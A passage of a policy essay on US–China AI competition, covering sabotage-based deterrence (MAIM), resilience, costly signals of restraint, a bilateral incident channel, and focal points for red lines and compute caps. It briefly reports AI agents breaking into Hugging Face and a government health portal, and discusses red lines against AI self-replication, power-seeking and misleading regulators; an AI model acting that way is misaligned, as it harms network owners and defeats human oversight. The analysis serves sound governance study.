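These replies make minor sabotage believable, but minor sabotage also does the least to stop a large programme. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Better security would widen the gap between what a state can credibly threaten and what would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other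 sabotage, only missile attacks would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. The example of the generals also counts against MAIM, because if a vague American threat has kept foreign hackers away from the power grid, it may keep them away from data centres too.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a victim may not know who attacked it and therefore whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rest on retaliation. Sabotage can ruin a project whoever carries it out, so developers have reason to fear it even if they could never trace it. This is a good answer if the aim is only to make the project fail. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect early attacks to serve as warnings that the target has crossed a line. A company whose systems keep failing needs to know which rival is responsible and what would satisfy it, so a saboteur cannot easily bargain while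 staying anonymous.

Delaney has put rough probabilities on the forecast for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The second figure counts only delays caused by actual attacks, so it leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat works without being carried out. Delaney does note that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected to be attacked and then to back down.

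### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial means convincing a state that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that the harm it would suffer would outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeded. Sabotage aimed only at an AI project is denial, whereas wider hostilities, at the top of the escalation ladder, are punishment. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial steadier, but that it may not deter anyone unless failure is almost certain.

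Abecassis doubts that sabotage could restrain the race. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and spread their work over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the strategy games about AI that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, though more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

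Rehman and colleagues add that a state that stops its own programme ends up about as badly off as one that loses its programme to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and an attempt that ends in sabotage is worth −10 because of the wasted effort. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing has an expected value of 100(1 − s) − 10s, which is better than giving up unless s is above about 91%. If a sabotaged attempt were worth 0 instead of −10, racing would be better unless sabotage were certain to succeed.

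Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat might steer it towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection and reveal how far it was prepared to go. These are real benefits, but they only slow the race, and a state that protects itself well also becomes harder to sabotage.

Their own proposal offers a stronger answer, because it aims to deter only fully automated research. A state that complies could keep its existing AI and go on improving it by ordinary means. If this is worth 60 to the state, sabotage needs only about a 36% chance of success to make racing the worse choice. Rehman and colleagues are therefore right about a threat that demands an end to all frontier development, but their objection is much weaker against a narrow one. The threat may be hard to keep narrow, however, since Abecassis's point about general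 abilities suggests that it would have to cover much ordinary AI as well.

The figure of 60 also assumes that a state will be safe if it complies, which requires its rival to hold back too and not sabotage it anyway. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would also accept limits on its own. But in the games that Abecassis describes, sabotage seems to have become routine. The threat then lacks the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. The states would need inspections to show that each was keeping to the bargain, and some way to show that covert attacks had stopped.

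Sabotage that only delays a rival might sometimes be enough. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap were still that size, an attack that set the Americans back six months could erase their lead without ending their programme. Since MAIM is meant to stop one state from getting superintelligence alone, this would count as a success. But the Americans could not easily tell whether China was enforcing restraint or trying to catch up, and in either case they would be tempted to sabotage China's projects in return.

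### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM suggests a closer likeness to nuclear deterrence than there is.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | An attempt to gain superintelligence alone, especially through fully automated research |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the attempt succeeds |
| What each side must keep | Weapons that survive an attack | The ability to reach the rival's projects |
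| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states can verify a safer arrangement |

Tan uses a formula to explain why retaliation can restrain nuclear powers. Suppose a first strike has probability π of disarming the enemy and otherwise brings retaliation that does damage D to the attacker. Ignoring any losses from the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than D(1 − π)/π. With a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize would have to be more than nine times the damage from retaliation. Tan argues that the AGI race has no equivalent, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not strike back. Rivals who share this belief have to act before anyone wins, as they would under MAIM.

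Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." A nuclear power could safely wait because enough of its weapons would survive an attack to let it retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to stop its rival, and the leading state has reason to finish before anyone can interfere. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity and might easily misread it.

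Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the difference. They call the comparison with MAD "pedagogical" and describe MAIM as preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. "Preventive attack" is a better term, both for this and for the attacks Katzke and Futerman describe. They also point out that MAD has worked even though reality never quite matched its assumptions. This is a reasonable answer to critics who reject MAIM merely because it differs from MAD, but it also means that the long absence of nuclear war is little evidence that MAIM would work.

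MAIM's defenders reply most broadly that the danger comes from the race itself. They argue that poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and mistaken attacks would threaten peace in any contest for superintelligence, and that MAIM would at least give states some agreed steps short of war. This is persuasive if states would sabotage each other anyway, but otherwise a policy of preparing for sabotage creates a new danger. Delaney roughly estimates that sabotage on the necessary scale is less likely than not.

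Some critics think the forecast is wrong. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on strategic stability. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields years before others, so no state would have a single moment in which to seize total dominance. He reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government yet behaves as though such a moment were near. But he accepts that this could change if a clear threshold on the way to superintelligence made either government believe it was about to lose.

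## The view that reassurance and resilience work better than threats

Supporters of MAIM want to restrain the race by making it dangerous. Other writers would rather reduce what a state gains by striking or rushing, and what it has to fear from coming second. They draw on Schelling's advice on keeping two nuclear powers from attacking each other out of fear.

### Forces that can wait

The householder and the burglar have to decide at once whether to shoot, because whoever waits may be shot first. If both wore good armour, either could wait to find out what the other meant to do. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin applied this reasoning to nuclear forces in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for.

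By this definition, arms control does not have to mean fewer weapons. Bombers on a known airfield may tempt an enemy to destroy them in a first strike, and that danger may tempt their owner to launch them on a doubtful warning. Missile submarines hidden at sea remove both temptations, so two rivals who replaced their bombers with submarines would be safer even with the same number of warheads.

Rivals who can wait can also use the time to talk. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line. Such a line lets a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack.

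### Riding out the race to AGI

Strategists say that a force can "ride out" an attack if it can absorb the blow and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, and to develop ways to counter new weapons that its rivals build with AI. Their aim is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, and to keep its options open afterwards. They do not offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it.

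*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, lists protective measures such as strengthening sites, spreading them out, keeping spare capacity and guarding key staff. A rival gains much less from attacking one of many sites with backups than from attacking a single crucial one. Countermeasures reduce the reward for rushing, because a state that can blunt its rival's new weapons has less to fear from coming second and less reason to cut corners on safety.

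These two kinds of protection affect a rival differently. Suppose China sees a 40% chance that an American project will lead to domination, values domination at −100, and expects to lose 20 by attacking the project. An attack that is sure to work spares China an expected loss of 40, so it is worthwhile. If the United States protects the project so that an attack has only a 40% chance of working, the attack spares China just 16, and China does better to hold back. But China still expects to lose 40 from the project, so it has a reason to race harder or to attack before the protection is in place.

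Suppose instead that China secures its nuclear forces and networks so well that the worst an American superintelligence could do to it is −30. Its expected loss falls to 12, so even an attack that was sure to work would not be worth 20. This is closer to Schelling's remedy, which required both sides' weapons to survive. American resilience protects the United States against a Chinese breakthrough, but it does not relieve China's fear of an American one. To relieve that fear, China would need its own rideout strategy, and the United States would have to tolerate it.

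Mazarr adds promises to resilience in a plan he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, but thinks the two countries could build on these promises, for example by working together against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for disaster recovery. It would also keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to get away with using superintelligence against it.

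This plan suits Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in small steps, which would give each side time to adapt. The anonymous review objects to Rideout that an AI system, unlike a nuclear missile, might improve itself, and that if it did so fast enough, resilience would only postpone defeat. This objection also applies to Mazarr's plan. The review also warns that Beijing could read dispersed and fortified data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr's plan makes this more likely because it includes concealment, and a state that hides part of its AI programme will find it harder to show that the programme is harmless.

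Resilience also takes money and engineers that a country could spend on racing. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that it may be worth the investment. He expects AI accidents to be a normal part of using the technology, and in his scenarios even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. The scenarios aren't evidence, but if he is right, states have a selfish reason to build resilience, which would also make the race calmer.

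### Ways to make a promise of restraint believable

A state that is falling behind still has to ask what the leader would do with overwhelming power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could answer if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival who believed it was might start a preventive war. The United States would therefore want to convince its rivals beforehand that it would not "trample" them, which they define as threatening their rivals' survival as countries. The rising player in the experiments on preventive war needed a binding promise of this kind.

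Words alone are cheap, so Patell and Guest look for signals that cost something. They use four types from the study of international relations.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Whether its later conduct matters | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly promises to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
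| Sunk cost | Now | No | The government pays for research on making AI models follow a rule to respect sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | No | The government commits itself to funding that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | The United States places valuable assets, such as AI chips, with a third party that can seize them |

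Sunk and instalment costs work better for threats than for reassurance. A state that mobilises its army at great expense shows that it cares about a dispute, because a state that cared less would not pay. But a peaceful government and an aggressive one would both pay to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one would pay more. If the war would cost either of them 50, the peaceful government would pay up to 50 to prevent it, while an aggressive government that also expected to gain 100 from later domination would pay up to 150. The aggressive government will pay any price that the peaceful one will, so paying does not show that a government is peaceful.

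The other two types do better because they penalise only a state that breaks its word. To strengthen a public promise, Congress could demand a say before any first strike, so that a president who ignored it would suffer more political damage. Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a quick attack by machines might meet neither condition. American voters might also forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it.

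A reducible cost does not depend on voters. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A superpower might get out of this arrangement by taking its chips back by force, just as Schelling's house buyer could get out of his bet by paying off the third party. But it would have to move against the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

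Patell and Guest also propose foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling a rival impossible or nearly impossible. This is like throwing away the steering wheel. For example, American AI models might refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, even on government orders. A rival who was sure of this would have no reason to fear them.

A rival would probably struggle to verify this. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would also have to know that no secret model existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even a model that followed the rule might invent a technology that people could use as a weapon, or help train a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider making each model refuse to help build such a successor,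 but they warn that this would be very difficult and would deliberately weaken people's ability to correct an AI system's goals.

A guarantee could instead apply to weapons. An "active shield" would fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would want to fake an attack to make it fire, and the enemy would want to hide a real one from it. A weapon that disables itself inside a particular country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. Neither would reassure a rival much if the United States also kept plenty of ordinary weapons.

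### When power outgrows the promise

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that most of these measures face. One, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty has to restrain a state after AI has made it far stronger.

Suppose the United States would lose 30 by breaking its promise, through reduced trade, damaged alliances and forfeited chips. If an aggressive American government could gain 20 by coercing China today, it would end up 10 worse off, so it would keep the promise. If AI then gave the United States overwhelming power and raised the gain to 200, the government would end up 170 better off by breaking the promise. The penalty may also shrink, because allies would hesitate to punish so strong a country and the forfeited chips would matter less to a much richer one. If the penalty fell to 10, the net gain would be 190. China can foresee this, so even a promise that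 binds the United States today may do little to reassure China.

In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain, here 200. No government is likely to risk that much to reassure a rival. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States could also agree to leave its deposit in place for a fixed period after its AI passed some threshold, giving rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

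The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A restrained president may lose an election, or may become less restrained once domination is within reach. In the model, a preventive war costs the rival c and being trampled costs it V. If there is a probability p that a restrained government will turn aggressive and break its promise, waiting costs the rival pV on average. It therefore waits only if

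p ≤ c/V

If China would lose 30 from a war and 100 from being dominated, it will wait rather than go to war as long as it puts the chance of being dominated at 30% or less. Changes of government matter when the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government as well as a peaceful one. A penalty of 200 would restrain both, so it would deal with this problem too.

The same inequality also provides the best argument for trying to reassure a rival. If the rival is badly worried but not certain of the danger, even an imperfect promise can prevent a war by bringing its fear below the threshold for attacking. China, for example, may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to trample China. Suppose China puts the probabilities of these at 90%, 90% and 50%. The overall danger is then about 41%, and China would attack. If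 American assurances lowered the last figure to 35%, the danger would fall to about 28%, and China would wait.

Some assurances could backfire by raising the other two figures. Patell and Guest note that new oversight rules for secret AI weapons would suggest that such weapons were on the way. They see ordinary diplomacy as a weak signal, but one that a government can keep repeating to give its rivals fresh evidence that its intentions have not changed.

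### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China took a first step toward communicating about AI in September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two measures a day later, but called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two texts differ more in wording than in substance. Neither government's description of the channel specified what would count as an incident.

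VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in the summer. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for deliberate American sabotage, especially if both governments had been threatening to sabotage each other's AI. A prompt call from Washington explaining that the breach was an accident could prevent that mistake if Beijing believed it, but a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation.

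Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's threshold is much higher, since an agent can break into a network without doing visible damage.

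In a speech in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. Their direct alert channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions".

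The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds is still involved in the decision, so neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping its word. The Marshall Plan's promise of larger allotments failed for a similar reason.

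Neither government treated the talks as a reason to compete less. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but added that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. If Chinese leaders believe that too, an incident channel may stop them from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they will still have reason to fear an American victory.

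## The view that red lines and pauses can rest on focal points

Rivals who want to slow down still have to agree on where to stop. Some writers on AI want them to agree on red lines, which are stated limits that are supposed to trigger a response when crossed. Others want a complete halt. Both groups borrow Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that two sides can settle on because each expects the other to expect it.

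### Schelling's questions

Schelling explored the idea with informal questionnaires. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Trains from New Haven arrived at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have picked another landmark.

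In another question, two people each claimed part of $100. They each received what they had claimed if the claims totaled $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. A split of $70 and $30 would have worked as well as any other, but 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

Schelling also tried questions in which the players' interests differed. If players A and B both chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both chose tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If they chose differently, neither got anything. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, so a randomly matched pair would have agreed about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. If everyone had tried for $3, no pair would have agreed. Most of the Bs settled for the smaller prize because people usually name heads first. Schelling wrote that players who need a signal to coordinate can't be choosy about where it comes from.

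### Limits in war

Schelling thought that enemies could limit a war in much the same way, through tacit bargaining, where they reach an understanding through their conduct with little or no explicit negotiation. Governments at war seldom talk freely or believe each other's declarations, so each side must be able to recognise a limit from the other's actions.

In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it in battle against each other. "No gas" was a rule that both sides could understand without guessing. Schelling granted that a more limited rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence, could have made sense, but each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind.

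In the Korean War, the United States generally kept its bombing south of the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, even after Chinese troops crossed it to fight. The river was on every map, and pilots could see it. Bombing beyond it would have looked like the start of a different war, because there was no equally obvious place to stop inside China.

"No nuclear weapons" was a less natural limit because, as Schelling pointed out, the smallest nuclear weapons need not do more damage than large conventional ones. The distinction mattered because everyone made it, and decades of restraint have since given it some of the force of a taboo. A government that fired one small nuclear weapon would struggle to show that it would not fire a larger one next.

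A limit of this kind has to be simple, discrete and recognisable to both sides, but it does not have to be fair or even especially sensible. Schelling defended an arbitrary stopping place by asking, "If not here, where?" A government that gives up an obvious line has to convince others that it will hold the next one.

### Focal points in the laboratory

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested Schelling's idea in an experiment. One group of participants answered questions however they liked, while another earned money by giving the same answer as an unseen partner. Asked to name a day of the year, about 6% of the first group wrote 25 December, compared with 44% of the second. Asked for a number, the first group most often wrote 7 (11%), while the second most often wrote 1 (40%). People who needed to agree looked for an answer that stood out to both partners rather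 than simply writing down their own favourites.

Schelling's claim about conflicting interests has fared worse. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked participants to imagine that they and a stranger could each go to Chicago's famous Sears Tower or to the AT&T Building across the street, and would win money only if they chose the same building. When each player would get $100 at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so a random pair would have met 82% of the time. When one player would get $101 and the other $100, and the building determined who got more, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If players in both roles chose it at that rate, pairs would have met about 52% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

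The money in the skyscraper game was imaginary, but Crawford and colleagues paid real money in a similar game in which players chose X or Y. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a payoff difference of as little as 2%, $5 against $5.10, made pairs in that game agree less often than if they had chosen at random.

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, had 142 students repeat the X–Y games in teams of two to see how players could do worse than chance. Each student had to write a message to persuade their teammate, and these messages revealed how they reasoned. When payoffs were equal, many asked what both teams should do and chose X because it comes first. When payoffs were unequal, most began by asking which option each side would want. One student, whose team stood to gain about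 four euro cents from X, wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", expected the other team to think the same, and chose X. If the other team had also expected its opponents to give in, it would have chosen Y and both would have got nothing.

Higher stakes do not seem to solve this problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes led people to agree more often when payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. Uncertainty about the payoffs helps only a little. Isoni and colleagues had pairs divide two discs on a screen, with one disc nearer to each player, so that "take the nearer one" was the obvious rule. The rule helped players less when their interests conflicted. Players who knew only their own payoffs did no better than those who could see the conflict. Players who knew neither side's exact payoffs did better, but not as well as players with no conflict.

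### Rivals who would lose unequally

The United States and China would lose different amounts from a pause in AI development. A limit at the current frontier would preserve the American lead, while a much lower one would remove most of it. Suppose the higher limit is worth 6 to the United States and 5 to China, the lower limit is worth 5 to the United States and 6 to China, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. These are the payoffs of a game of X and Y. Two governments can talk, so they are less likely than the students to fail to coordinate by accident, but each can still hold out for the limit it prefers, hoping the other will give way.

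Failing to agree may also hurt states less than it hurt the students, who got nothing if they disagreed. If the United States valued continued racing at 5.5, it would reject the lower limit, however prominent that limit was. If it valued racing at 7, it would reject both limits. A focal point helps rivals choose among agreements that each prefers to no agreement, but it cannot create that preference.

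One experiment suggests that equal treatment can be a focal point and so reduce the conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe a game by Faillo and colleagues (2017) with three options, which paid the two players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. Although each player could earn more from one of the other options, 69% of players chose the third. When the third option paid 9 and 8, only 5.6% did. Equal treatment was also a focal point when Schelling's respondents divided the $100. Negotiators on AI would find it harder to identify equal treatment, because the same rule can burden a leader and a follower very unequally.

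The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a somewhat encouraging precedent. It limited the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, and the three powers kept to the battleship limits for more than a decade despite the unequal terms. But Japan resented its share and left when the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

### The lines proposed for AI

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing that set out five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. None should seek power unduly, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.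 Scientists from both leading countries had named the same dangers, which at least gave their governments a common place to start.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with Nobel laureates among its signatories, went further by asking governments for an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. It did not specify the lines, but its organisers separately listed examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that impersonate people without disclosure, copy themselves without permission or cannot be switched off immediately.

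MIRI's demand, "Shut it all down", is blunter. The essay *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* defends it by arguing that a large group can coordinate on only about five words. As people pass on a longer proposal, they change it to suit themselves. Adding "if we see evidence of unprompted deception" would lead companies to argue about what counts as evidence. If a simple demand gets garbled, people can correct it because they can guess what everyone else is supporting.

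Simplicity also helps slogans that favour racing. The essay gives the example of "We must beat China", which it treats as dangerous because the more Americans act on it, the more reason China has to race. The essay also applies Schelling's concept more loosely than he did. Supporters of a slogan already want roughly the same thing, whereas the enemies in the wars Schelling discussed had to recognise a limit while trying to defeat each other.

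A different approach limits the computation used to train a model, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic). The best-known figure is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above that figure, until Trump revoked the order in 2025. California used the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties from 10²⁵. These rules do not stop anyone from training a larger model. Proposals for a ban have set the number lower. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft text for a worldwide moratorium.

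The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

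The table gives a rough rating of how well each line meets Schelling's conditions, and of how closely it follows the danger.

| Proposed line | Prominence | Observability | Discreteness | Relation to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | Medium: five short rules, known mainly to specialists | Low: outsiders would have to test the systems | Low: depends on words such as "unduly" and "substantially" | Close |
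| Global Call's examples | High for the call, low for any one line | Mixed: impersonation is easier to see than a missing off switch | Mostly low | Close for some examples, weak for others |
| "Shut it all down" | High | Medium: data centres are visible, research is not | Medium: a halt is clear, but "it" needs defining | Broad: it would also stop harmless work |
| 10²⁶ operations | Medium: several laws use the number | Medium: requires access to developers' records | High | Loose, and weaker each year |
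| 10²⁴ and 10²² operations, proposed by Scher and colleagues | Low: two round numbers among several | High if inspectors have full access | High | Loose unless algorithms stop improving |

### Countable computation and blurred behaviour

Computation is attractive because people can count it. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues would require states to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. A cluster of that size would need about a week at full speed for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would take a long time.

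The 10²⁴ limit is hard to defend because 10²³ and 10²⁵ are just as round, whereas "no gas" had no close alternatives. A government that wants a higher limit can answer Schelling's question, "If not here, where?", with another power of ten. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* makes this objection to every compute limit, but allows that a number could become a focal point once enough people had adopted it. The use of 10²⁶ in law may be a first step towards such adoption.

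A fixed limit on computation also permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three annually. If that continued, after a little more than four years a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would once have needed 10²⁶. *Taking control* proposed the same limit two years before Scher and colleagues did. At that rate, by the time of their proposal, the limit would already have permitted models that originally needed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

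Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself. Newer models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a limit on training does not cover that computation.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but a new model's abilities are so hard to predict that they limit computation instead, as an "available proxy". To keep better algorithms from producing more capable models within that limit, they would restrict research on such algorithms and have inspectors check that monitored training used only approved techniques. These rules bring back the ambiguity that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid, because an inspector can count chips but has to judge whether a mathematician's work on efficient training is innocent.

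They also propose revising the limit. An international technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Revising the limit as the technology changes would keep it closer to the actual danger, but each revision reopens the question of who gains from it. Whichever state would lose from a new limit benefits from delay and can veto the change.

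Lines drawn around behaviour, unlike compute thresholds, directly address what people fear. A system that copies itself onto other computers against its owner's wishes is alarming however much computation went into training it. But it is hard to decide when a system has crossed such a line. The Beijing rule on cyberattacks, for example, would cover the Hugging Face break-in only if the losses were "serious". Self-improvement also comes in degrees, so a line against it raises the same problem.

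Even the bluntest demand becomes complicated when written down. The draft by Scher and colleagues is close to a legal version of "Shut it all down", and it needs 20 definitions, including one of artificial intelligence that they admit may be too broad. Treaties usually need definitions, so this objection isn't fatal, but the public would be rallying around the slogan while governments watched for breaches of the definitions.

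### The dispute over the Global Call

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an organiser of the Global Call, defended it online against a critic who had come to doubt that it was a good idea. The critic argued that a red line is a clear threshold that brings drastic action when crossed, and that almost none of the call's examples had such a threshold. Governments already used AI for mass surveillance, the critic said, and AI systems already impersonated people. The critic then made up three bad "red lines", against AI that threatened jobs, spread inaccurate information or used too much local water, and said they fitted the call's format just as well. The critic warned that people had signed with very different rules in mind and would quarrel when they discovered this.

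Segerie replied that the call was a first step, and that its demand for binding international prohibitions already set it apart from ordinary calls for regulation. He agreed that behavioural lines had grey areas but thought an arbitrary threshold could still coordinate people. He gave the example of aviation and nuclear power, where the rule might be a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The figure could have had one zero more or fewer, he said, and what mattered was that a threshold existed. He added that a technical body could turn the broad lines into exact ones and update them as the science improved. He suggested borrowing a threshold from OpenAI's safety framework that would halt development if AI made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

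Segerie is right that arbitrary lines can work. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, though there was no physical reason to prefer 150 to 140. But an airline must follow the safety figure its regulator sets, whereas states would have to choose a figure themselves, and they would have different interests in where to set it. Handing the choice to experts would not remove that conflict, because each government would care which experts were chosen and what they measured.

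A focal point exists only if each party expects the others to have the same line in mind. The critic's strongest point is that signatures on a text without agreed lines cannot show this. The call may still have made people expect that governments would choose some line. Segerie counted 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates asking for global regulation, and thought this worthwhile even if the policy never came about. Such publicity can lead governments to negotiate, but it does little to help them choose between 10²⁴ operations and a test for self-replication.

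### Choosing a line and enforcing it

Agreeing on a line does not give states a reason to respect it. A state might gain by secretly breaking a pause while its rival held back, whereas two people who have arranged to meet at Grand Central gain nothing by going somewhere else.

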